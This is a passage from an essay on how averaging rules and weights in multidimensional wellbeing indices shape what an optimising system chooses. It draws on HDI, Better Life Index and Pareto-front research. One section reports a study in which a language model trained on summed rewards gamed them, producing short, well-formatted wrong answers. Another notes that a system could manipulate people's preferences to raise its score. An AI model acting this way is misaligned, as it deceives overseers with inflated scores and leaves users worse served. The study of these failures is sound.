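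In the three-domain example, two averaging rules can rank countries identically but lead an optimiser to very different choices. Suppose three countries have budgets of 1, 2 and 3, and each divides its budget equally among the domains. Multiplying all the outcomes by the same factor multiplies every generalised mean by that factor, so every rule ranks the countries in the same order. The rank correlation between the arithmetic mean and the minimum is exactly 1, and a statistician who tested the two rules on these countries would conclude that the choice between them made no difference. Yet a system with a budget of 1 would choose (3, 0, 0) to maximise the arithmetic mean and (0.55, 0.55, 0.55) to maximise the minimum.

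Engineer, King and Roy (2008) worked out such an optimum for the HDI in *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning*. They modelled a planner who maximises the index with limited resources, using the arithmetic formula of the time. The best plans tended to minimise consumption and put as much as possible into health and education, because moving a dollar from consumption to health leaves national income unchanged and can raise life expectancy. This tendency is hard to see in the HDI table, since the countries at the top also consume a great deal. Engineer and colleagues also found that the income component had no effect except to distort the split between health and education.

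AI developers meet the same problem when they train language models on several rewards at once. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using the sum of three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Over five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model shifted to short, well-formatted wrong answers.

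On three mathematics benchmarks, training lowered average accuracy from 55.9% to 37.5% but raised the average of the three criteria from 46.0 to 75.4. Yuan and colleagues then tried a method that keeps shifting weight to whichever reward is lagging. With this method, accuracy reached 60.7% and the average of the three criteria was 66.8. Choosing between the two trained models by the arithmetic mean would have meant picking the one that got far fewer answers right. Fixed weights with twice as much on accuracy as on each other reward brought accuracy only to 45.9%, still below the untrained model's.

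Unlike in the budget example, the unbalanced profile was never the true optimum, because a correct, well-formatted answer of acceptable length would have earned the full 3 points. Training got stuck there because correct answers became too rare for the model to learn from. The harm also depended on how the rewards were related. When Yuan and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which largely improve together, the plain sum scored 78.9 and their method 79.5. That fits the review's finding that the averaging rule matters little when indicators rise together. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, describes a similar failure in a search agent, where a weighted sum of rewards improved grounding, cost and redundancy while the share of exactly correct answers dropped.

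The most direct comparison of two averaging rules comes from drug design. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to modify molecules so that some properties improved while others stayed stable. Before this training, the model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Using the arithmetic mean of the property scores as the reward lowered success to 24.2%, while using the geometric mean raised it to 39.7%. The model trained on the arithmetic mean also altered the original molecules much more. These results come from one benchmark and a fairly small model, but the two runs differed only in the averaging rule.

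Gao and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the Pareto front. If the front between two properties bends inwards, so that compromises fall below the straight line between the extremes, maximising a weighted sum always selects an extreme. They argue that maximising the geometric mean selects a balanced compromise instead, but this holds only if the front does not bend too sharply. For example, an extreme with scores of (1, 0.1) has a higher geometric mean than a compromise with scores of (0.3, 0.3), by 0.32 to 0.30, although the compromise has the higher minimum.

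Da Silva Vieira and colleagues similarly warn that when a fully compensatory index becomes a policy target, policymakers have an incentive to improve whatever is easiest to improve, even while the environment or basic needs deteriorate. Limited compensation weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

### A few policies for every value of p

If the choice of p matters and people can't agree on it, designers could compute good policies for the whole range of p and let people choose among them. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Each policy affects several stakeholders, who each have their own reward, and a generalised mean with exponent p combines these rewards. At p = 1 the system maximises the average reward, and as p falls towards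 minus infinity it gives increasing priority to the worst-off stakeholder.

They call a set of policies a portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the set achieves a chosen share, α, of the best possible score. Their algorithm starts at a very negative p, where the best policy is also close to the best for the minimum. It finds that policy and searches for a higher p up to which the policy still achieves α. It then finds the best policy at the new p and repeats the search until p reaches 1.

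Kim and colleagues proved that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest and α is the target. This bound does not depend on the number of stakeholders. If rewards differ by at most a factor of ten and the target is 90%, their proof gives an upper limit of about 45 policies.

In three experiments they needed far fewer. The first simulated an agency distributing aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster. The second used a real programme in India, run by the non-profit ARMMAN, in which health workers can phone only some of the mothers enrolled in a mobile health service. The third simulated a taxi choosing among four routes. For each portfolio, the table shows the lowest share of the best score it achieved at any p tested.

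| Experiment | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 with five |
| Health calls | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 with seven |
| Taxi routes | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 with ten |

In the health programme, the choice of p hardly mattered, since a single policy came within 8% of the best score under every rule. In the disaster simulation, the single policy fell 29% short of the best score at some values of p, so the choice would have mattered to officials there. The best score here is the highest among a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained. The taxi results are uneven, and Kim and colleagues attribute one dip to randomness in training.

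These portfolios average over people or groups, whereas a wellbeing index averages over dimensions. The mathematics still applies, because the proof requires only several positive rewards, whatever they represent. A planning system could use the same algorithm to produce a few budgets that together cover every p, and a government could compare them without first choosing an averaging rule.

The guarantee and the moral argument do not carry over so easily. The guarantee requires every reward to be above zero, and the bound grows without limit as the smallest reward approaches zero. The review's data show that dimension scores can be zero, so designers would need goalposts that keep scores well above zero. The moral argument changes because, although giving priority to the worst-off group is a familiar principle of fairness, a dimension may score lowest simply because statisticians set its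 upper goalpost very high. If the scores are national averages, a low p also protects the weakest dimension without necessarily helping the people who are worst off.

A portfolio is also much less practical for covering disagreement about weights than about the averaging rule. Gupta, Moondra and Singh studied both problems for costs, such as the distances that different groups travel to a pharmacy, in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025). The number of solutions needed to cover every rule between minimising the total cost and minimising the largest one grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives. The number needed to cover every set of weights in a weighted sum can grow exponentially, and they proved that no method can avoid this in general. The averaging rule has only one parameter, while an index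 with eleven dimensions has ten weights that can vary independently.

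## Who sets the weights

A small portfolio of policies can't cover every set of weights, so designers need a method for choosing weights. *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) sorts these methods into three classes. Data-driven methods compute weights from the distribution of outcomes alone. Normative methods use only value judgements, such as those of a committee. Hybrid methods combine data on outcomes with people's own valuations.

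One objection to data-driven methods, which goes back to David Hume, is that facts about how people live can't establish what makes a life good. Normative methods avoid this problem, but their users have to decide whose judgements count. People disagree about the good life, so any single set of weights imposes some people's views on others.

A weight also isn't quite a measure of importance, because the trade-offs depend on the scales and the averaging rule too. Someone who chooses weights without seeing the scales doesn't know what trade-offs they are choosing.

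### One survey, several sets of weights

Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, computed nine sets of weights from one survey of 1,552 people in Flanders, Belgium. Respondents reported how well they were doing in nine dimensions of life, how important each dimension was to them and how satisfied they were with life overall. The table shows six of the sets for five of the dimensions, in per cent.

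| Source of weights | Health | Education | Living standard | Work | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Equal weights on the HDI's dimensions only | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Principal components | 11 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Most favourable weights | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Life-satisfaction regression | 7 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 21 |
| The same, adjusted for personality, age, sex and nationality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 23 |

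The choice of weights affects who counts as worst off. Decancq and colleagues put people in this group if they scored below 60% of the median. Under at least one of the nine sets of weights, 13.7% of the population was in the group, but only 1.2% was in it under all nine. For about nine in ten of the people whom a system meant to help the worst off might help, getting that help would therefore depend on the weights.

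### Weights computed from the data

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across the people or countries in the data. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that what varies most may not be what matters most. The method gives high weights to indicators that move together and low weights to those unrelated to the others. This is odd, because the main reason to measure several dimensions is that they can diverge. When the method gives environmental indicators negative weights, as it did in the paper's fictitious data, a system maximising the index could raise it by damaging the environment.

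The *benefit of the doubt* method gives each country the weights that make its own score as high as possible. Its defenders want to avoid judging a country by someone else's priorities. But if the weights only have to add up to 1, all the weight goes to the country's best dimension, and the index equals its score on that dimension. This is the limit of the generalised mean as p goes to plus infinity, the opposite extreme from the minimum. A system maximising this index would keep improving whatever the country already does best and ignore everything else.

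Designers usually prevent this by setting a lower limit on each weight. The Flemish study used a limit of 5% and chose the weights that most favoured an average respondent. Even so, a gain in relationships counted twelve times as much as an equal gain in any other dimension. Decancq and Lugo add that a person may do well in a dimension because it is easy to achieve rather than because they value it.

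Data-driven weights cause a further problem when a system can change the data. Some poverty indices weight each deprivation by the share of people who don't suffer from it, on the theory that people feel a lack more keenly when few others share it. Suppose 60% of a population lacks clean water. The weight is 0.4, and water contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to measured poverty. If the share without clean water rises to 90%, the weight falls to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.09. A system minimising this index could score better by depriving more people of clean water. Designers can remove this incentive by fixing the weights in advance, but the weights would then reflect conditions in one arbitrary year.

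### Equal weights and expert weights

Most index designers use equal or otherwise arbitrary weights, according to Decancq and Lugo's literature survey. With equal weights, the weight on each part of life depends on how designers divide life into dimensions. In the Flemish data, health gets 11% if the index has nine dimensions and 33% if it has the HDI's three. If the HDI split health into physical and mental health, the two together would have half the total weight. A system maximising an equally weighted index would therefore give most weight to the parts of life that designers split into the most dimensions.

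Decancq and colleagues also simulated a vote on the weights. They measured each respondent's support for a set of weights as the share of pairs of dimensions that the weights ranked in the same order as the respondent did. Equal weights received the least support, 24%, and the most popular set received only 40%. The scoring method partly explains the low figure for equal weights, because they rank every pair as a tie and so could match only respondents who had rated both dimensions the same. Someone who considers health slightly more important than work would count as opposing equal weights, but might still prefer them to a scheme that puts 60% on relationships.

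Designers who don't want to rely on their own judgement can consult experts. In the *budget allocation* method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the dimensions. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, experts compare dimensions two at a time and say which is more important and by how much. Decancq and Lugo describe an index of active citizenship whose weights came from 27 sociologists, political scientists, policymakers and educationalists. A system using such weights serves the experts' priorities, which may differ from those of the people it affects.

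Experts don't always reject equal weights. Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire wrote in 2006 that equal weighting was "universally considered to be wrong", but when they asked development researchers around the world to rate the HDI's components from zero to ten, the average weights didn't differ significantly from equal ones. This supports the HDI less than it seems to, because the researchers rated the components and not the trade-offs between them. Someone can consider health, education and income equally important and still disagree with how much income offsets a year of schooling in the HDI.

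### Weights from life satisfaction

Hybrid methods try to derive the weights from the population. In one approach, people rate their satisfaction with life in a survey, and a regression estimates how strongly each dimension predicts the rating. The coefficients become the weights.

The Flemish respondents rated health as the most important of the nine dimensions. But after the researchers adjusted for personality and other characteristics, health, education and the standard of living all received a weight of zero. A system maximising this index would spend nothing on health unless better health also improved people's scores in work or relationships.

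Part of the explanation is statistical. Decancq and colleagues set a weight to zero whenever the coefficient was negative or not statistically significant, so a zero may mean only that the sample was too small to detect an effect. The effects of strongly correlated dimensions are also hard to separate by regression.

A larger sample would help with both problems, but the coefficients would still describe associations. Cheerful people may report both better relationships and higher life satisfaction, in which case improving relationships could raise satisfaction by less than the regression predicts. People also adapt to their circumstances. If people with a chronic illness have learned to be content, the regression will assign the illness a low weight, even if they would give up a great deal to be cured.

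### Weights from choices

Another way to set weights is to ask people what they would choose. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in a few of them.

The method treats a person's wellbeing as a function u of the levels of all the aspects, w₁, w₂ and so on. For small changes, the effect on wellbeing is approximately:

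**Change in u = Σ (marginal utility of aspect j) × (change in wⱼ)**

The marginal utility of an aspect is how much wellbeing rises when that aspect improves slightly. Only the relative sizes matter, and the researchers could estimate these from choices. Each screen showed two options for the next four years, and the options differed in two, three, four or six randomly selected aspects. One option might be "somewhat higher" on health and the other "much higher" on freedom of choice. Respondents used a six-point scale to indicate which option they preferred and how strongly.

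The main analysis covered 4,608 people, each of whom made 11 personal choices and voted on 5 national policies. A coefficient of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifted the average answer by 46% of the scale.

| Aspect, in personal choices | Rank among the 108 main aspects |
|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 1 |
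| Happiness of your family | 2 |
| Your health | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 4 |
| Financial security | 6 |
| Freedom of choice | 9 |
| Life satisfaction | 11 |
| How much of the time you feel happy | 31 |
| Not feeling anxious | 92 |

These results suggest that a system serving only life satisfaction or happiness would neglect much of what people say they want. They also show that the weights depend on the question asked. When respondents voted on national policies instead of making personal choices, freedom of choice rose from ninth to first among these aspects, and avoiding pain rose from 49th to 10th. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which appeared only in the policy votes, had a coefficient of 0.39 and outranked them all. GDP came near the bottom. A designer who used weights from the personal choices to run a government would ignore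 what the same respondents said they wanted from one.

Political groups disagreed much more about priorities for policy than about priorities for their own lives. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives. People's ability to have and raise children ranked eighth among conservatives and 111th among liberals. An average of the two groups' weights would match hardly anyone's view on either issue.

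Stated choices can also differ from real ones. Social status, power over others and high relative income ranked at the bottom, although other research finds that people care about them a great deal. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that respondents may have reported the preferences they would like to have, and see this as a possible advantage because a policymaker might reasonably prefer to serve people's considered values.

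The weights apply only to small changes, which is a more serious limitation for an optimizing system. Someone might give up a lot of leisure for a little more financial security when money is tight, but not once they are rich. A system that kept using the original weights would keep adding financial security long after the person had stopped wanting more. To avoid this, it would need to survey people again as their circumstances changed. The study also pooled answers across respondents, because 11 choices are far too few to estimate one person's weights on more than a hundred aspects.

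### The Better Life Index

The OECD's Better Life Index, online since 2011, lets visitors to its website set the weights by rating the importance of each topic from 0 to 5. The 11 topics are housing, income, jobs, community, education, environment, civic engagement, health, life satisfaction, safety and work-life balance. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) describes the system and analyses the ratings that visitors chose to share.

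The website averages a country's normalised indicators within each topic and then takes an arithmetic mean across topics. If r₁ to r₁₁ are the visitor's ratings and x₁ to x₁₁ are the country's topic scores, the index is:

**(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r₁₁x₁₁) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₁)**

Only the relative sizes of the ratings matter. A visitor who rates everything 5 gets the same ranking as one who rates everything 1, with each topic counting for 9.1%. If health gets 5 and the other ten topics get 4, health counts for 5/45, or 11.1%. The scale also limits any one topic to 5/15, or a third, of the total weight unless the visitor gives another topic zero.

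Balestra and colleagues point out that visitors never face a trade-off directly and may not realise that the website treats their ratings as relative. This is harmless when the result is a ranking on a screen, but a system acting on the ratings would make trade-offs that the visitors never considered.

By December 2017 the website had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 users had shared their ratings. Users in OECD countries gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Income came ninth, ahead of only community and civic engagement. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and users aged 55 and over gave more weight to the environment and health than users under 25 did. Education, jobs and civic engagement were especially important to users in South America, while safety and work-life balance were especially important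 to those in Asia-Pacific.

These users are not a representative sample. Only 41% were women and 3% were 65 or older, while 57% were between 15 and 34. Balestra and colleagues think most were highly educated, but they had no data on education for the full sample. The website also couldn't detect repeat submissions from the same person. Resce and Maynard (2018), in *What matters most to people around the world?*, noted that no representative survey of priorities for the index existed and instead estimated them from Twitter posts, whose writers are also self-selected.

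Users who answered an extended questionnaire tended to give more weight to topics they were already satisfied with. This held for nine of the eleven topics, including health, jobs, housing and safety. The same pattern appeared in eight of the Flemish survey's nine dimensions, though the correlations were small. People may pursue what they value and so end up doing well at it, or they may learn to value what they have. If the second explanation is right, a system that follows these weights will neglect the areas where people's lives are going badly.

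How much the weights affect a ranking depends on the data. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 analysis of 329 American metropolitan areas in which 134 could come first and 150 could come last under some set of weights. Fifty-nine could come either first or last, depending on the weights. As with the averaging rule, the choice of weights matters less when the dimensions are strongly correlated. For the Better Life Index, Jérôme Kasparian and Antoine Rolland found in 2012 that several countries could come first with suitable weights, but that most pairs of countries stayed in the same order whatever the weights.

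### A separate system for each user

User-set weights could specify an AI system's objective in two ways. In the first, each person has their own system, which follows their weights. This avoids imposing one person's values on another, as long as the system's decisions mainly affect its user.

However, an arithmetic mean is a crude way to follow someone's weights. Suppose an assistant divides a user's ten spare hours a week between paid work and exercise. Each hour of work adds 2 points to the user's income score, and each hour of exercise adds 1.5 points to their health score. If the user rates income 4 and health 5, an hour of work is worth 8 and an hour of exercise 7.5, so the assistant schedules ten hours of work. If the user lowers income to 3, an hour of work is worth 6, and the assistant schedules ten hours of exercise. With ratings of 3 and 4, every possible split scores the same.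 No ratings make the assistant prefer five hours of each. In other cases, some options can't even tie for the best score, whatever the weights.

Some language-model systems let users set the weights at run time, for example to change the balance between helpfulness and caution. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced *rewarded soups*. They trained several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and averaged the copies' internal parameters in whatever proportions a user wanted. This produces a new balance without further training. In 2025, Baijiong Lin and colleagues published PARM, which instead leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate reward model to guide it as it generates text. The reward model takes the user's weights as an input.

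These methods make it easy to give each user a different objective, but a higher weight does not guarantee a better result, as Yuan and colleagues found when they doubled the weight on correct answers. A user who raises the weight on accuracy needs to know whether accuracy improves.

### One system for everyone

Many decisions can't follow each person's weights separately. A city has one transport network, so a system that plans it has to pool the weights of everyone who uses it. The obvious method is to scale each person's weights to add up to 1 and then average them.

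This is equivalent to maximising the sum of the users' scores. If user i gives weight wᵢₖ to dimension k, and the city's score in that dimension is xₖ, the user's own index is Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ. Adding up the indices of n users gives:

**Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ = Σₖ (Σᵢ wᵢₖ) xₖ = n × Σₖ (average weight of k) × xₖ**

The right-hand side is n times the pooled index, so the same choice maximises both. Without normalising, a user who rated everything 5 would have five times the influence of one who rated everything 1. But normalising also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, even if the plan would change some people's lives far more than others'.

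Maximising a weighted sum can leave a minority with nothing. Suppose a city can spend its budget on jobs or the environment, and a unit of money raises either score by the same amount. Most residents give jobs a weight of 0.6 and the environment 0.4, while a minority gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the minority is 10% of the population, the average weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the system spends everything on jobs. It does the same for any minority smaller than 20%. Above 20%, it spends everything on the environment, although up to four in five residents would have preferred jobs.

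Changing the averaging rule can prevent these jumps. If the city maximises a weighted geometric mean of the two scores, with the pooled weights as exponents, it divides the budget in proportion to the weights. With a 10% minority, it spends 55% on jobs and 45% on the environment. By their original weighted sums, each majority member scores 0.51 instead of 0.60, and each minority member scores 0.46 instead of 0.10. The total is lower, but the minority's preferences now affect the result in proportion to its size.

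Pooling also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the minority in this example were 40% of the population, the majority could still win by claiming to give jobs a weight of 1, which would raise the average weight on jobs from 0.40 to 0.64. Users of the Better Life Index website have no reason to do this, because their ratings don't decide anything.

People who never submit weights have no influence on the pooled index, although the system's decisions affect them too. Balestra and colleagues decided against correcting for this by giving underrepresented groups more weight, because that could make the sample less representative in other ways, such as education. Their figures also suggest that reweighting would have little effect. After controlling for age, region and national conditions, they found that men gave income only 0.64 percentage points more weight than women did. Raising the share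 of women from 41% to 51% would therefore lower income's average weight by about 0.06 percentage points.

Age, sex, region and national living conditions together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in users' weights, so a designer can't infer a person's missing weights from those of people who are similar in these respects. A random sample of the population would be a much better basis for a shared objective than ratings from even a large number of volunteers.

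### Converting everything into income

Weights from preferences can also be used to calculate *equivalent income*, the income that, combined with a reference level of everything else, a person would consider as good as their actual situation. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example in which person A earns €50,000 and has a health score of 70 out of 100, while person B earns €40,000 and has perfect health. If both would give up €1,000 for each additional point of health, A's equivalent income at perfect health is €20,000 and B's is €40,000, so B is better off.

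Marc Fleurbaey's January 2026 brief for IPSP gives a general formula:

**u = f₁⁻¹ ( f₁(d₁) + Σ (wₖ/w₁) × [fₖ(dₖ) − fₖ(dₖ\*)] )**

Here d₁ is the person's income, dₖ is their level in another dimension and dₖ\* is the reference level for that dimension. The functions f put each dimension on a scale, and f₁⁻¹ converts the result back into income. The sum covers every dimension except income. In the example, all the scales are linear and wₖ/w₁ is 1,000, so A's equivalent income is 50,000 + 1,000 × (70 − 100) = 20,000. With a logarithmic scale for income, the deduction is a percentage of income, so a relative weight of 0.01 per point of health would reduce A's income by 26%, to about €37,000.

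The formula uses only relative weights, which can differ from person to person. It is also calculated for each person, so it reflects overlapping disadvantages that national averages miss. Suppose A and B swapped health scores. Average income and average health would stay the same, but A's equivalent income would rise from €20,000 to €50,000 and B's would fall from €40,000 to €10,000. The average equivalent income would still be €30,000, but an index that gives priority to the worst-off, such as the geometric mean of the two equivalent incomes, would fall from about €28,300 to €22,400.

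Someone still has to choose the reference levels, and when preferences differ, this choice can decide who counts as worse off. Suppose A values a point of health at €1,000 and B values it at €200. With perfect health as the reference, A's equivalent income is €20,000 and B's is €40,000. With a reference of 70, A's is €50,000 and B's is €46,000. A system directing money to the worse-off person would help A in the first case and B in the second. Fleurbaey recommends "good" or "normal" reference levels, so that the measure shows how far people fall short of them. Another drawback of respecting different preferences is that the measure can rank a person who has more of everything as worse off.

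Personal weights create another risk if a system can influence what people want. Suppose a system persuaded A that health was worth only €100 a point. A's equivalent income would rise from €20,000 to €47,000 without any improvement in A's health or income. The JRC notes that even irrelevant details, such as the order of survey questions, can change the preferences people report. Designers could reduce the risk by measuring preferences before the system acts and having someone else run the survey, but they would then have to decide when a genuine change of mind should count.

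The broader of the two illustrative indices from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP follows a similar approach. It first adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality, upward for countries that are more equal than the global median in a fixed base year and downward for those that are less equal. It then reduces the result for each non-monetary dimension, such as health or environmental quality, in which the country falls short of a benchmark.

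Unlike the inequality adjustment, the adjustment for non-monetary dimensions works in only one direction. If the benchmark for life expectancy were 74 years, a country at 82 would score no higher than one at 74 with the same income and inequality. A system maximising the index in the first country could let life expectancy fall by eight years in exchange for any increase in income. Losses below the benchmark would lower the score, but enough extra income could still offset them.

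The expert group wants the size of each reduction to reflect people's preferences. It says researchers have estimated suitable weights for life expectancy, but not for some other dimensions. Until they do, anyone who builds the index must either leave those dimensions out, which gives them a weight of zero, or choose their weights another way.

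## Leaving the dashboard unaggregated

Designers who can't find defensible weights can leave the indicators separate. Without weights, one option still ranks above another if it Pareto-dominates it. All other pairs remain unranked, so the dashboard gives only a *partial ordering*. How much a system can decide with it depends on how often one option dominates another.

### How fast dominance runs out

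Suppose a system compares two options on m indicators, and each option is equally likely to score better on any indicator, independently of the others. A particular option then has a 1/2^m chance of dominating the other, meaning that it scores better on all m indicators. Since either option could be the dominant one, the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−m). This is 1 in 4 for three indicators, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1 in a billion for the 31 indicators in the UN expert group's dashboard. With 31 indicators, a system would have to generate about 46,000 options before it could expect to find a pair in which one dominates the other.

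Real indicators are not independent. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved that one country outranks another under all weights only if it dominates the other, and counted how often this happens. In the 2004 HDI data, it held for 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs of countries. The table compares their counts for several indices with the shares that independent indicators would produce.

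| Index | Indicators | Pairs ranked by dominance | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance Index, in two groups | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| The same index, in six groups | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| The same index, in ten groups | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The HDI does well because its indicators mostly rise together. Adding an indicator matters only if it ranks some countries differently from the existing indicators. Listing life expectancy twice on a dashboard, for example, would leave every comparison unchanged.

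Dominance also avoids the problems with scales. Foster and colleagues show that dominance comparisons hold under any rescaling that preserves the order within each indicator. Moving the HDI's minimum goalposts changes the monetary value the index implicitly places on a year of life, but it would not reverse any dominance comparison.

However, the 69.8% figure comes from comparing countries as different as Norway and Niger. Among the ten countries with the highest HDI, dominance ranked only 4 of 45 pairs. A planner's options for one country are likely to be even harder to rank, because they compete for the same money. In the earlier example of a budget for health, education and safety, no way of spending the whole budget dominates any other, so a system using dominance could rule out wasting money but couldn't choose how to divide it among the three.

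### Ranking pairs on which the weights agree

Amartya Sen's *intersection approach* ranks more pairs of options than dominance does by ruling out some weights. Designers decide which sets of weights are admissible, and the system ranks one option above another only if every admissible set produces that order. Admitting every possible set gives the same result as dominance, while admitting only one gives an ordinary index.

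In the opening section's choice between policy A and the revised policy B, for example, A is better if a year of healthy life is worth more than $1,500. If everyone consulted values a year at $2,000 to $5,000, the system can choose A without settling on a figure. If their valuations range from $1,000 to $5,000, the system leaves the two policies unranked.

Narrowing the range of allowed weights can let the system rank many more pairs of countries. When Foster and colleagues limited the weight on each HDI dimension to between 25% and 50%, they could rank 91.8% of all pairs and 21 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. A weighted sum is linear in the weights, so if one country leads another at the extreme points of the admissible set, it leads everywhere in between. With three dimensions, the system therefore needs to check only three sets of weights.

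Their method also shows how easily a change in weights can reverse a published ranking. In 2004 Australia's HDI was 0.006 higher than Sweden's, and Ireland's was 0.006 higher than Canada's. Australia led Sweden on every dimension, so no weights could reverse their order. But Canada scored higher than Ireland on health, and moving five percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two dimensions put Canada ahead. In a companion paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth relate the range of weights to how confident designers are in their initial choice.

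If the admissible weights are those of the people affected, the intersection approach protects minorities, but it can also produce deadlock. In the earlier example of a city dividing its budget between jobs and the environment, adding up the weights let the majority take everything. Under the intersection approach, moving money in either direction makes either the majority or the minority worse off by its own weights, so the city cannot rank any way of spending the full budget against any other.

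### When dominance conflicts with people's preferences

Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, raised a more basic objection. They proved that, unless everyone has identical preferences, the intersection approach conflicts with the Pareto principle, which requires respect for people's own preferences. The objection applies to using the approach to judge which of two people is better off, as a system would have to do if it directed help to the worst off.

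In a hypothetical example of this conflict, Ana gives health three times the weight of income, and Ben does the reverse.

| | Before | After | Own judgement of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Health 8, income 2 | Health 3, income 7 | Worse |
| Ben | Health 9, income 3 | Health 2, income 6 | Better |

Before the change, Ben has more of both, so by dominance he is better off than Ana. After it, Ana has more of both, so she is better off than Ben. But Ana considers herself worse off than before and Ben considers himself better off, which would mean his lead had grown. A system cannot accept all four judgements without contradicting itself.

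Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, explains that someone with more of everything may be far from the mix they want, while someone with less is close to theirs. He keeps people's preferences and applies dominance only along a single line of situations, such as those with equal amounts of health and income. The system then finds the point on the line that each person considers as good as their actual situation. Ana's score falls from 6.5 to 4, and Ben's rises from 4.5 to 5.

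These numbers are consistent with each person's preferences, but they rank Ana above Ben before the change, when he had more of both. Equivalent income uses the same method with a line along which only income varies, so it has the same drawback.

The objection is much weaker when a system compares policies for a whole city, because everyone faces the same set of outcomes. If each resident's weights are admissible, the system ranks one policy above another only when no resident's weights favour the lower-ranked one, so following the intersection approach also respects residents' preferences.

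### Computing the front and handing over the choice

A system can narrow down its options without ranking every pair. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no available option is better. He imagines that Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may have good reasons for either choice and be unable to judge one better or the two equal. Both options are then maximal but not optimal, and he can still reject anything worse than both.

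On a dashboard, the maximal options are those on the Pareto front. Multi-objective optimization computes this front, or a sample of it, and leaves the final choice to a person. One common method sets a minimum for every indicator except one, maximises the remaining indicator, and repeats the search with different minimums. Evolutionary algorithms instead start with many candidate solutions, then repeatedly discard those that others dominate and make small random changes to the rest.

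Both methods work poorly with a large dashboard. Covering a front in steps of a tenth of each indicator's range takes roughly 100 points for three indicators and 10^30 for 31. An evolutionary algorithm also has little basis for discarding candidates, because almost none dominates another. Kim and colleagues add that even a complete front does not help decision-makers weigh the trade-offs.

Someone therefore has to shorten the list, and the method affects the result. For the Indian health programme, Kim and colleagues produced a portfolio of three policies and showed how each would affect people of different ages and education levels. Staff can compare three policies, but they will never see a policy that scores badly on every generalised mean, even if they would have preferred it.

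A system can also shorten the list by asking questions. Suppose a minister chooses policy A over policy B. If she trades years for income at a constant rate, she must value a year at $1,500 or more. The system can then drop every option that would rank first only at a lower value, and ask about another pair. This is the intersection approach, with the minister's answers narrowing the range of admissible weights. The results are only as reliable as the assumption that she trades at a constant rate, which is false if she values additional income less as people get richer.

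### What weighted sums miss

Designers often try to trace the Pareto front by maximising a weighted sum many times with different weights, but this can miss options that people would want. For example, three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two indicators are all on the front, because none dominates another. If the first indicator has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the options' weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two sums is always at least 0.5, so no weights select (0.4, 0.4).

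A minister looking at the dashboard might well choose it, since it is the only option that leaves no indicator at zero. A system that maximises the minimum, or any generalised mean with p below about 0.76, would choose it too.

Another rule, the weighted *Chebyshev* scalarization, can select any of the three, depending on the weights. It multiplies each indicator's shortfall from its ideal value by a weight and minimises the largest result. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each extreme option and 0.3 for the compromise, (0.4, 0.4). The rule selects the compromise when the weight on the first indicator is between 0.375 and 0.625, and one of the extremes outside that range. Designers who want to offer users the whole front should therefore let them adjust the weights in a rule like this one.

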